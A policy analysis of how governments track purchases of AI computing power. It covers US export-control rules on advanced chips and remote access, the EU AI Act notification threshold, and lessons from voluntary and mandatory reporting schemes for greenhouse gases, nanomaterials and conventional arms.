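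In September 2024 BIS, the export control agency, proposed a permanent rule to carry this out. It would have covered American citizens and companies, and anyone else located in the United States. They would have had to report every quarter if they were doing either of two things or planned to within six months:

- training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations
- acquiring a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with its machines linked at more than 300 gigabits per second

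BIS would then have sent questions about the security of the training, the results of safety tests and who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Companies would have had 30 days to answer.

Performing 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision and half as many at 8-bit. The two thresholds are roughly consistent, since 101,000 chips at 40 percent utilisation would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. But the second threshold applied to each cluster separately, so a developer could have had 200,000 chips in five clusters of 40,000 without any of them reaching the threshold. Only the owner or developer would have reported to BIS, so BIS would have had no seller's report to compare with theirs.

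President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. BIS had not finalized the proposal by then and does not appear to have done so since.

An earlier proposal, from January 2024, would have required reports from cloud providers. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024) explains that American providers would have had to identify each account's ultimate owner, whether the customer was American or foreign, and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report any transaction for a foreign person that could lead to the training of a large model useful for malicious cyber activity. The proposal rested partly on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so it kept some legal basis after 2025, but it too seems to have gone no further.

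Even together, the two proposals would have left some large compute purchases unreported. If an American developer rented 20,000 chips from an American cloud provider, the provider would have known who the customer was but would not have had to report the rental. The developer would have had to report only if it planned a training run above 10²⁶ operations.

### One buyer's allowance across many sellers

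A week before the change of president, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with several exceptions. One of these, Low Processing Performance, directly addressed buyers who split their orders.

Under this exception, a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, in a calendar year without a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) notes that the rule did not restrict the number of shipments as long as the total stayed within the limit. Sellers could not check a buyer's total from their own books, so the rule relied on the buyer to certify it.

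Suppose a buyer has already received 700 H100s from each of two sellers and orders another 700 from a third. Without a certificate, the third seller would see only an order well below the 1,700-chip limit. An honest certificate would show that the buyer has already received 1,400 chips, so the seller can ship only 300 more.

This was the first American rule aimed at a buyer's total purchases, but it relied on the buyer, the only party with a motive to understate that total. The limit applied to each "individual ultimate consignee", so how well it worked also depended on whether sellers knew which companies belonged together. The allowance reset each January, so a buyer could have taken 1,700 chips in December and 1,700 more a few weeks later.

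Large operators could apply for a different authorisation, which would have let them build data centres around the world without separate licences. In return, they had to report to BIS and keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. A company can show that it meets such a condition only if it counts all its chips worldwide.

Nobody found out how well these tallies would have worked. Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), and that month BIS told its staff not to enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and American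 allies had protested the rule's effects. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the small-quantity exception among the provisions removed.

Older restrictions on China stayed in force throughout. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going.

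BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) had also changed how the agency reviews licence applications for some chips bound for China. It limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. A company that sells 400,000 chips of one model for American use could send at most 200,000 to China and Macau. Applying the limit requires counting the seller's sales rather than any buyer's purchases. That count still depends on where the chips end up, which the seller may have to estimate.

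### The rule of November 2026

Until recently, BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. It took that position in a 2009 advisory opinion and repeated it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A cloud company that let a foreign customer use its machines shipped nothing to that customer, so there was no export to control.

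An interim final rule on advanced AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026, although BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027. A supplier now needs a licence to ship these chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from restricted countries. These are Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as being from a restricted country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company is covered.

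The threshold of 759 H100s applies to a single data centre or to the combined total across several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, the total is 800 and the supplier needs a licence. If the sites are not linked, each is counted separately and falls well below the threshold.

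It is less clear how to count several restricted customers at one site. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies rent 400 H100s each. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS counts the access that companies covered by the rule receive at the data centre, which suggests a total of 800. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the threshold as access for "a company", which suggests two separate counts of 400. A cautious operator would add the two companies' chips.

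The new threshold applies to each data centre or linked group of data centres, rather than to one buyer's total across all sellers, as the Diffusion Rule's exception did. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,000 in all, without any operator crossing the threshold. However, connecting the chips closely enough for one large training run might turn the sites into linked data centres.

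In other ways the rule goes further than earlier controls. It covers a customer from a permitted country that uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company. It also applies after delivery. If a data centre bought chips for local customers and later rents 800 of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell their buyers about this duty.

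Data centres that already served restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that fail to obtain one may "face future export restrictions". That should worry operators that plan to expand or need replacement parts more than those that have all the chips they want. Applying also discloses the contract to BIS, which may not have known about it.

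### Monthly reports

Separately from the rule on remote access, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. The law firm Holland & Knight says the requirement also covers the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

For the first five countries, companies with US headquarters and their subsidiaries are exempt as long as BIS receives monthly reports. Katten says the recipients must report. Morrison Foerster and WilmerHale say the supplier must, and Morrison Foerster specifies the exporter, re-exporter or transferor. On that more detailed reading, the seller reports the sale and the American buyer benefits from the exemption.

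Each report is due by the first business day of the following month. National Law Review lists its contents:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock number and export classification
- its TPP and quantity
- the date of the transaction

This is close to what a register of compute purchases would need. Because each report names the ultimate parent, BIS could add up an American company's purchases across subsidiaries and suppliers. If one supplier reports 3,000 chips for a company's Malaysian subsidiary and another reports 2,000 for its Singaporean one, BIS can see that the parent has acquired 5,000. However, the rule does not limit that total, and only the supplier reports each sale.

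These reports omit chips shipped under a licence, although BIS learns about those from the licence application. The reports also cover who owns the chips rather than who rents them. If an American cloud company receives 5,000 chips in Malaysia and rents them to hundreds of customers, the supplier doesn't have to list those customers' contracts unless it counts the customers as additional end users.

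### When a data centre will not answer

The licence requirement for remote access depends on what the supplier knows, which would normally reward suppliers for not asking. The rule therefore requires a supplier to find out whether a foreign data centre's customers are restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Export law already counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge.

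Katten and WilmerHale read the rule to mean that if the data centre refuses to answer, or can't, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. Jones Day and National Law Review describe the missing answer as a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve before going ahead. The two readings differ in how far the supplier can use other evidence to resolve the doubt.

Suppose an operator in Norway orders 800 H100s for $32 million and declines to discuss its customers because their contracts are confidential. A supplier that delivers anyway risks an export violation, so it will probably hold back the chips until it gets an answer or a licence. The operator can usually avoid the delay by showing that none of its customers is from a restricted country. Operators that can show this have good reason to, so those that stay silent look more suspicious.

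The law here requires suppliers to treat silence as bad news, which outsiders do by choice in the theory of unravelling. An operator that is "unable to provide" the information faces the same consequence as one that refuses, so a firm cannot excuse its silence by saying it has nothing to disclose. This is hard on a small operator whose customers sublet their capacity, but otherwise operators could escape that consequence by not keeping records.

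The presumption creates a legal risk for a seller with a hidden contract, even in a cash sale. This risk does not depend on whether the buyer will pay.

The presumption works less well against an operator that lies, because a plausible but false list of customers may let through a delivery that a refusal to answer would have stopped. False statements are an offence under export law, but an American supplier may struggle to check who owns a customer registered in a third country. The presumption also doesn't change the rule that criminal penalties require a wilful breach. The operator's answers go to the supplier, which must keep them on record but doesn't routinely send them to BIS.

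### What BIS still does not hear about

The table shows what the rule would bring to BIS's attention for some typical transactions, assuming that everyone complies.

| Transaction | What BIS receives |
|---|---|
| A supplier sends 800 H100s to an American cloud company's site in Malaysia | An entry in a monthly report |
| A supplier sends 800 H100s to a Malaysian-owned company's site in Malaysia | A licence application |
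| A supplier sends 800 H100s to a Japanese operator with no restricted customers | No routine report, though the supplier keeps records of its checks |
| A Chinese company rents 800 H100s at one site in Japan | A licence application |
| A Chinese company rents 400 H100s from each of two unconnected operators in Japan | Nothing |
| A Chinese online shop rents 800 H100s in Japan only to recommend products | A filing to claim an exemption |
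| An American distributor sells 800 H100s to an American laboratory for use at home | Nothing |

The exemption in the second-to-last transaction covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content and may not generate anything new. A supplier that wants to use the exemption has to report the arrangement, so this reporting is conditional, like the monthly reports.

The last row matters most for any scheme to track large AI developers. No federal rule now appears to require buyers or sellers to report an ordinary purchase of chips for use inside the United States, or a domestic cloud lease, whatever its size. If BIS had adopted its September 2024 proposal, buyers would have had to report clusters of about 101,000 H100s or more, but not smaller ones. Companies disclose some purchases under securities law, as happened with Anthropic's commitments, but usually long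 after signing the contracts.

Chinese customers of data centres in the United States may also fall outside the rule. It requires a licence to export chips to a foreign country or transfer them within one, and the chips these customers use stay in the United States.

### The government's reasons and the objections

BIS (2026) justifies the rule on grounds of consistency, saying that remote access through third countries let Chinese companies get around the ban on buying advanced chips. The argument is reasonable, since a model trained on rented chips in Malaysia can be as capable as one trained on the same chips in Shanghai. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the dangers BIS has in mind include faster development of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

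John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had used for years, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

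The most serious objection concerns legal authority. Congress has given BIS power over exports of goods, software and technology, and BIS had said that computing services were none of these. It had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. WilmerHale therefore finds it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. The doubt seems weakest for new shipments, since BIS can plainly refuse to license a chip because of how the buyer will use it. It is stronger for chips that a foreign company lawfully bought years ago and now wants to rent out.

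BIS also claims that some earlier rentals were already unlawful, citing an October 2023 rule that forbade exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS reads the rule as covering data centres where a Chinese company was the exclusive or main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. National Law Review mocks the idea that companies have been under such a ban since 2023 without noticing, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable.

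The older rule, as BIS reads it, can cover deals that fall below the new threshold. A Chinese company that uses 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a data centre stays below 759 chips but has 60 percent of the capacity. BIS says companies that broke the older rule should report themselves. A supplier that does so may get a smaller penalty, but it also concedes that BIS's disputed reading is correct and gives the agency a list of past customers. A supplier that expects a court to reject that reading has good reason to wait.

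Other complaints are about the rule's scope and wording. WilmerHale considers the threshold low and points out that the Diffusion Rule's exception allowed more than twice as much computing power without a licence. The rule also doesn't specify which prohibition an existing data centre would break if it missed the 90-day deadline. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve restricted customers from the rest. That may be a sensible way to comply, but it could also help an operator keep each group of machines below the threshold.

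### Reports due in Europe and Malaysia

The European Union requires reports on models instead of chips. Under its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission if training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the American proposal of 2024. The developer must do so within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan large runs in advance, they may have to notify the Commission before training has finished. This rule has applied since August 2025 to models placed on the EU market, wherever they were trained.

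The law presumes that a model above the threshold poses a systemic risk, and it places further testing and security duties on the developer. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. If a developer does not report the model and the Commission finds out, the Commission can designate it as posing a systemic risk, and since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to impose fines.

With 20,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation, a developer reaches 10²⁵ operations in about 15 days. But it could run the same chips all year on smaller models and never have to notify anyone, and chip suppliers have no part in the process. The notification therefore shows that a developer had access to a lot of compute, but not where it came from or how much more the developer has.

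Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use is closer to a register of hardware. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives no threshold, starting date or penalty for the plan, so for now the trade minister has only stated an intention. If the plan becomes law, officials could compare a site's declared chips with its power use. An operator that reported 2,000 H100s, which draw about two megawatts, but used ten megawatts would need to explain the difference. Officials could also check declared imports against the monthly reports that American suppliers send to BIS, if the two governments agreed to share them.

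### Bills before Congress

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that BIS supported, would settle much of the argument about legal authority by extending export law to remote access through cloud services. WilmerHale noted in November 2026 that the bill had some support from both parties but had not become law.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require that before advanced chips are exported, they have a way to verify their location. Exporters would also have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip had moved elsewhere, reached an unauthorised user or been tampered with. Sellers would therefore have to report on chips after the sale, which neither the monthly reports nor the licence applications ensure.

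Both bills concern foreign access to American technology, and neither would require an American laboratory or its supplier to report a purchase for domestic use. Any bill that the outgoing Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

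## How voluntary and mandatory reporting compare in practice

The United States dropped most of its planned compute reporting before any company had to comply, and the monthly export reports are too new to judge. Evidence on how firms respond to such schemes therefore has to come from other fields. A simple rule helps in reading it. A firm has reason to report when

benefit of reporting + chance of detection × penalty for silence ≥ cost of reporting

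The cost of reporting includes staff time and whatever the firm loses when others learn what it has bought. If reporting costs a firm $2 million and brings it a benefit of $0.5 million, and the authorities detect one in ten firms that don't report, the penalty must be at least $15 million to make reporting worthwhile. A voluntary scheme has no penalty, so it must raise the benefit to $2 million.

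Benefits and penalties can also be combined. Raising the benefit to $1.5 million would cut the necessary penalty to $5 million, as would tripling the chance of detection. But disclosure costs some firms much more than others. A developer that would lose $20 million by revealing a secret cluster won't do so for a benefit of $2 million, and under the original terms it would take a penalty of $195 million to persuade it. A modest benefit therefore attracts mainly the firms that lose little by disclosing.

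### Joining and then complying

The rule covers whether a firm files a report, but a firm can also file a false one. A simple model from 2026 treats the two decisions together. A developer can stay outside an AI agreement, join and follow its rules, or join and secretly break them. Staying outside is worth zero, and the other two choices are worth

following the rules: V − C − hF

cheating: V + G − H − pF

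Here V is the value of membership, C the cost of following the rules, G the extra gain from cheating, H the cost of hiding it and F the penalty. The chance of a penalty is p for a cheat and h for an honest member whom the inspectors wrongly accuse. Honest membership is the best choice only if

(G + C − H)/(p − h) < F < (V − C)/h

In the model's example, V is 0.48, C is 0.20, G is 0.35 and H is 0.10, which could stand for billions of euros. Inspectors penalise half of cheats and 6 percent of honest members. The penalty must lie between about 1.02 and 4.67. Below that range members cheat, and above it honest developers stay out for fear of a wrongful penalty. If inspectors wrongly penalised about 19 percent of honest members, no penalty would meet both conditions. Unlike a larger penalty, better detection deters cheating without putting off honest members.

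In the model, joining an agreement benefits developers more when the agreement covers more of the industry. With a penalty of 1.46, they benefit only if members with credibly verified compute account for more than 36 percent of the relevant capacity. An agreement could therefore fail to start even though developers would want to belong once it was running.

The numbers are illustrative, and the model follows one developer making one decision. It assumes that each increase in coverage adds the same value and leaves out how its variables affect one another. A real developer would also change its plans if it suspected a rival of cheating.

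### True reports that mislead

A 1992 US law created a register where companies could voluntarily report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. *Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared electricity companies' reports with their actual emissions. An earlier version of the study, described in the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), compared eight years of voluntary reports with fuel records that the companies had to file with a federal regulator. For 323 of the 550 reports (59 percent), actual emissions had risen.

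The companies may have reported truthfully, because they could cover the whole company or only selected projects, and could measure reductions against any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years or a hypothetical baseline. A company whose emissions rose from 10 million to 10.5 million tonnes could therefore report a reduction of 200,000 tonnes at one improved plant. By 1999, according to the NRDC, an American environmental group, 100 power companies had reported reductions from more than 450 projects, while the industry's emissions were 20.3 percent above their 1990 level.

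Companies that stayed out of the register reduced their emissions over the same period. Participants tended to be large companies facing growing demand, so this doesn't show that joining made companies pollute more. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, warn that such programmes are hard to evaluate when the decision to join may be related to the outcome. The warning applies to Kim and Lyon's finding that participation had no significant effect on carbon intensity, but much less to their main result, which compares what companies reported with what the same companies emitted.

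The evidence on why companies joined is weaker. In the 2007 account, companies joined more often in states with many members of environmental groups, but in the published paper, pressure from such groups made joining less likely.

In 2006 the Department of Energy tightened the rules for its voluntary greenhouse gas register and required company-wide figures. Companies had the prospect of a reward for meeting the tougher rules, because President George W. Bush had wanted the register to support credits under a future emissions trading scheme, but no national scheme followed. By 2025 the department was proposing to rescind the rules on reporting and verification. Lewis (2025) supported the proposal on behalf of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group, in *Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*. If a compute register offered developers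 credit under some future law, that reward would be similarly uncertain.

A developer could also copy the power companies' method by reporting only one cluster. A compute register would need to require a total for the whole corporate group, with a fixed date and unit, and would need other records to check that total against. Researchers could test the power companies' claims because the law already required the companies to file fuel records, but no comparable federal records exist for chips bought and used inside the United States.

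### Who answers a voluntary request

Nanomaterials contain particles so small that they can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. In the 2000s, neither the British nor the American government knew enough about the risks to decide how to regulate the industry, so both began by asking companies for information. The British environment ministry wanted to gather evidence before debating controls (Defra, 2009).

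The British scheme opened in September 2006. *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008) records nine submissions by May 2008, seven of them from industry. The next quarterly report put the total at eleven (CSEP Library, 2009).

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did more to recruit participants, contacting more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and presenting its scheme at over 30 meetings. According to the EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), 16 companies and associations had sent information by the deadline of July 2008, six months after the launch. By December, 29 had sent information, covering 123 materials. Only four companies agreed to help produce new safety data, which fits the reporting rule, since running new tests costs far more than sending existing information.

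The EPA called the interim results a success, though it acknowledged that the data still had many gaps and said it was considering using its compulsory powers. The Environmental Defense Fund was more critical of the same report. Its *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* (2009) pointed out that the submissions covered less than 10 percent of the more than 1,000 nanomaterials that the EPA thought were probably in commercial production. The group had favoured mandatory reporting from the start, but the low coverage is hard to dispute.

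France made reporting compulsory in 2013 for companies that make, import or distribute more than 100 grams of such substances a year. The Food Packaging Forum reports that the authorities received 3,409 declarations from 933 declarants in the first round. They excluded about a fifth as errors, which left 2,776. France included distributors, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with Britain's eleven submissions. But the gap is so large that the legal duty probably explains much of it.

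The quality of the French data was poor. *Nanomaterials* (2020), by the French health and safety agency ANSES, examined 52,000 reports filed from 2013 to 2017. ANSES could not use 90 percent of the data on characteristics such as particle size, and only 10 percent of the reports gave correct information on how companies used the materials. ANSES attributes much of the problem to the flexibility that the authorities initially gave companies, and suggests a system to check the data. Without one, companies probably faced little more risk of trouble for filing a careless report than a careful one.

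Compute reports could avoid some of these problems, because a seller knows how many chips it has sold and of which model, whereas a distributor of sunscreen may never have measured the particles in it. Reports on how customers use compute would be closer to the French case, since a provider would have to estimate utilisation or ask the customer about its work.

### Reports from both sides of a trade

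The UN Register of Conventional Arms is the closest analogue to a register of compute purchases. Since 1993 the UN has asked all its members to report their imports and exports of seven kinds of major weapons each year. Reporting is voluntary, but the exporter and the importer can each report the same transfer, so researchers can compare their reports.

*Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (Wezeman 2019) compared exporters' reports with importers' reports. The exporters' reports contained 306 entries, of which 81 concerned buyers that had also filed a report. Only 20 of the 81 matched an entry from the buyer, although Wezeman accepted differences of up to 25 percent in the number of weapons. When the comparison started from the importers' reports, 20 of 53 entries matched.

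Earlier checks also found large gaps. The Acronym Institute reports 40 matches out of 96 for 1997. SIPRI (2015), a peace research institute in Stockholm, examined 50 transfers between states that had both filed reports. Five matched exactly, six appeared in both reports with different numbers, and 39 appeared in only one state's report. The three checks used different methods, so they don't establish a trend, but in each one fewer than half of the entries matched.

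Many mismatches have innocent causes. States count a transfer on different dates or put the same weapon in different categories. The United States leaves out weapons it leases or lends because it still owns them, while the states that receive them often report them. A compute register would have the same problem with leased chips unless its rules specified how both sides should record them.

Wezeman also raises the possibility that some exporters and importers agree to leave out a transfer. In 2017, for example, Russia delivered at least four tanks to Belarus, and neither country reported them, although the delivery had been announced publicly. There is no proof of an agreement, but comparing the two reports would not have revealed the delivery. Secrecy is less effective when only one country withholds the information. Australia declined to say how many missiles or launchers it had imported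 from the United States, but the American report gave the number as four.

Participation fell from 124 states in 2001 to 48 for 2017, a quarter of the UN's members. Part of the fall comes from states with nothing to declare no longer reporting. In 2000–2003, 59 percent of submissions recorded no transfers, compared with 10 percent for 2020 (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin 2022, *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers*). Losing these empty reports matters because outsiders then can't tell a state that bought nothing from one that is hiding a purchase.

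Even so, UNODA, the UN office that runs the register, estimates that it captures about 90 percent of the volume of the global arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. Half of the exporters' entries for 2017 were for sales to buyers that had not reported, so the register includes many purchases that only the seller disclosed.

Such reports can have practical uses. In 2008 pirates seized a ship carrying weapons from Ukraine to Kenya, shortly after Ukraine had listed deliveries to Kenya in its report for 2007. Investigators later found that at least some weapons sent to Kenya had gone on to South Sudan. Because Ukraine's report was public, it helped start a debate in Kenya about the government's role.

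This is the strongest of these voluntary records, but it isn't purely voluntary. Holtom and colleagues note that many of the largest exporters report because their own laws or regulations require it.

### The same states under a legal duty

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, requires its members to report each year almost the same information that the voluntary register covers. By March 2019, 54 of the 89 states required to report for 2017 had done so, or 61 percent, compared with 25 percent for the voluntary register. However, states choose whether to join the treaty, so its members may simply be more open than other states.

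A comparison among treaty members partly removes this problem. Wezeman's figures imply that 35 of them reported to both systems for 2017. Another 18 UN members reported only to the treaty secretariat, and one reported only to the voluntary register. Those 18 had already collected most of the data needed for the register but didn't submit it. The obvious explanation is that the treaty legally requires reports, but it also covers small arms, which concern more states, and lets members keep their reports private.

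The share of annual reports required by the Arms Trade Treaty that states kept private rose from 7 percent for 2015 to 34 percent for 2020, according to the Stimson Center's *Private ATT Reporting* (2025). UNIDIR's *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022) counted 63 treaty reports for 2021 by late August 2022, of which 41 were public. The UN's voluntary arms register had 40 reports, all public. Mandatory reporting therefore gave governments more information about one another but gave the public hardly any more.

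Many states still miss their deadlines. By 27 August 2026, almost three months after the latest deadline, 61 percent of the 115 states due to report had done so, according to *Status of Reporting* (Nijs 2026). In an earlier presentation, Nijs showed that 68 percent of 113 states had submitted the previous year's reports by March 2026, though these were due in May 2025. The duty to report also does not seem to improve accuracy. Wezeman found only marginal differences between the two reports when a state reported to both systems for 2017.

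### The two approaches side by side

The table brings these records together. "Voluntary" and "mandatory" refer to whether reporting is required, so the treaty counts as mandatory even though states choose to join it.

| | Voluntary schemes | Mandatory schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Arms register: 25% of states for 2017, but an estimated 90% of trade. US nanomaterials: under 10% of materials | Arms treaty: 61% of states due for 2017. French nanomaterials: 933 declarants in the first round |
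| Accuracy | Greenhouse gases: emissions had risen in 59% of reports. Arms register: 20 of 81 checkable exports matched | French nanomaterials: 90% of data on characteristics unusable |
| Speed of adoption | Arms register: UN resolution in 1991, first reports in 1993 | Arms treaty: opened for signature in 2013, first annual reports in 2016 |
| Cost | US nanomaterials: officials contacted over 150 companies and got 29 participants | French nanomaterials: 52,000 reports in five years, many of poor quality |
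| Secrecy | Arms register: every report public, but some states withhold missile numbers | Arms treaty: 35% of the reports for 2021 closed to the public |
| Reach across borders | Arms register: open to all UN members | Arms treaty: binds only its members. French nanomaterials: exports left out |
| Avoidance | Stay silent, or report only favourable projects | Stay outside, miss the deadline or file unusable data |

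The clearest advantage of mandatory reporting is that more parties report. Neither approach has a good record on accuracy. The voluntary schemes started faster, but the British one had hardly any participants 20 months later, so starting early achieved little. None of these sources measures the burden on the firm or state that files a report, and the entries on cost cover only part of the officials' work.

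### Combining the two approaches

Joining the treaty is voluntary, but its duties are binding on members. Its weakness is that the states that matter most may be outside it. In 2019, 59 UN members had neither signed nor joined it, including several major exporters and most importers in the Middle East and Asia. Large developers might likewise stay out of a compute agreement with strict duties, unless membership brought something they needed, such as easier access to chips.

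A government can also start with voluntary reporting and state in advance what would make it compulsory. The nanomaterials schemes had no clear trigger of this kind. In 2005 an advisory committee told the EPA to judge its scheme partly by the participation rate and the quality of the information, but it set no threshold for success. The EPA could therefore call the scheme a success with 29 participants, even though critics thought that number showed it had failed.

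For compute, a law might make reporting compulsory if, after 12 months, voluntary reports covered less than 90 percent of the TPP sold, or if audits found errors in more than 5 percent of the reports. The audit condition would stop sellers from meeting the target with reports like the French ones. Parliament or Congress would have to pass the law at the outset, because sellers could otherwise count on years of delay.

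Such a trigger gives a seller a reason to report only if that seller's own silence might set off the trigger. Reporting costs the firm in the opening example $2 million and brings it a benefit of $0.5 million. If compulsory reporting would cost it another $10 million, it will report voluntarily when its silence raises the chance of compulsion by at least 15 percentage points. A company that sells 80 percent of all AI chips knows that coverage can't reach 90 percent without it, whereas the maker of one nanomaterial among a thousand had almost no influence on the outcome. A trigger should work better on chip sellers than it would have on nanomaterials companies, although a dominant seller might welcome a law that also bound its competitors.

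The White House accord on AI safety puts no comparable pressure on companies. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* reports that the administration did not directly answer questions about how it would monitor the companies. David Robinson, who recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

An easier way to combine the two is to reuse reports that the law already requires. Treaty members can now let the secretariat pass their reports to the voluntary arms register. Eighteen agreed to this for their 2021 reports. Eleven of them were already in the register's count of 40, so the change should have raised the total to 47. Similarly, chip suppliers could allow the US Commerce Department to copy their monthly export reports to a voluntary register. This would take them almost no extra work, but it would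 not cover domestic sales.

### How far these records apply to compute

Compute has even fewer major sellers than the arms trade. Holtom and colleagues cite SIPRI's estimate that the five largest arms exporters accounted for 75 percent of export volume in 2012–2021, and the top 20 for 98 percent. Nvidia dominates AI chips, so reports from it and a few other sellers could cover most new chips even if no buyer reported.

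The arms register also has a gap that would matter for compute. States are asked to report their imports and exports, but reporting weapons they make for themselves is optional, and only four states did so in their submissions in 2022. Google and Amazon design AI chips and use many of them in their own data centres. A register of sales would miss those chips unless it also recorded what companies make for their own use.

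Because compute purchases are large, the cost of reporting should deter fewer parties than it did in the nanomaterials schemes. A $2 million reporting cost would be about 6 percent of a $32 million order for 800 chips, but only 0.5 percent of a $400 million order for 10,000. A register that began with large orders would also receive few enough reports to check each one, whereas France collected reports from anyone handling more than 100 grams of nanomaterials. But buyers could split their orders to avoid reporting.

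Annual reporting of compute purchases would be too slow. States report to the UN Register of Conventional Arms by 31 May on the previous year's transfers, so a delivery in January may not appear for 17 months. A developer could train several models on its new chips in that time.

Rivalry between buyers is the biggest obstacle to voluntary reporting. Only three of the ten largest arms importers of 2013–2017 reported for 2017, compared with nine of the ten largest exporters. In the Middle East, where tensions were high, one of 15 states reported, while 36 of 47 did in Europe. Rivalry can't be the whole explanation, because African states, many of which lack the staff to compile reports, took part even less, and India and Pakistan reported their imports for many years despite their rivalry. Large AI developers have plenty of staff, so any that didn't report would be choosing not to.

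Chip sellers may also be less willing to report than arms exporters. A state that buys fighter aircraft can't easily switch suppliers to avoid disclosure, but an AI developer that values secrecy might place its next order with a seller that doesn't report. The first seller to join a voluntary register would therefore risk losing customers. A legal duty on all sellers in a country would remove the risk of losing them to domestic competitors, but foreign chip makers could still offer secrecy.
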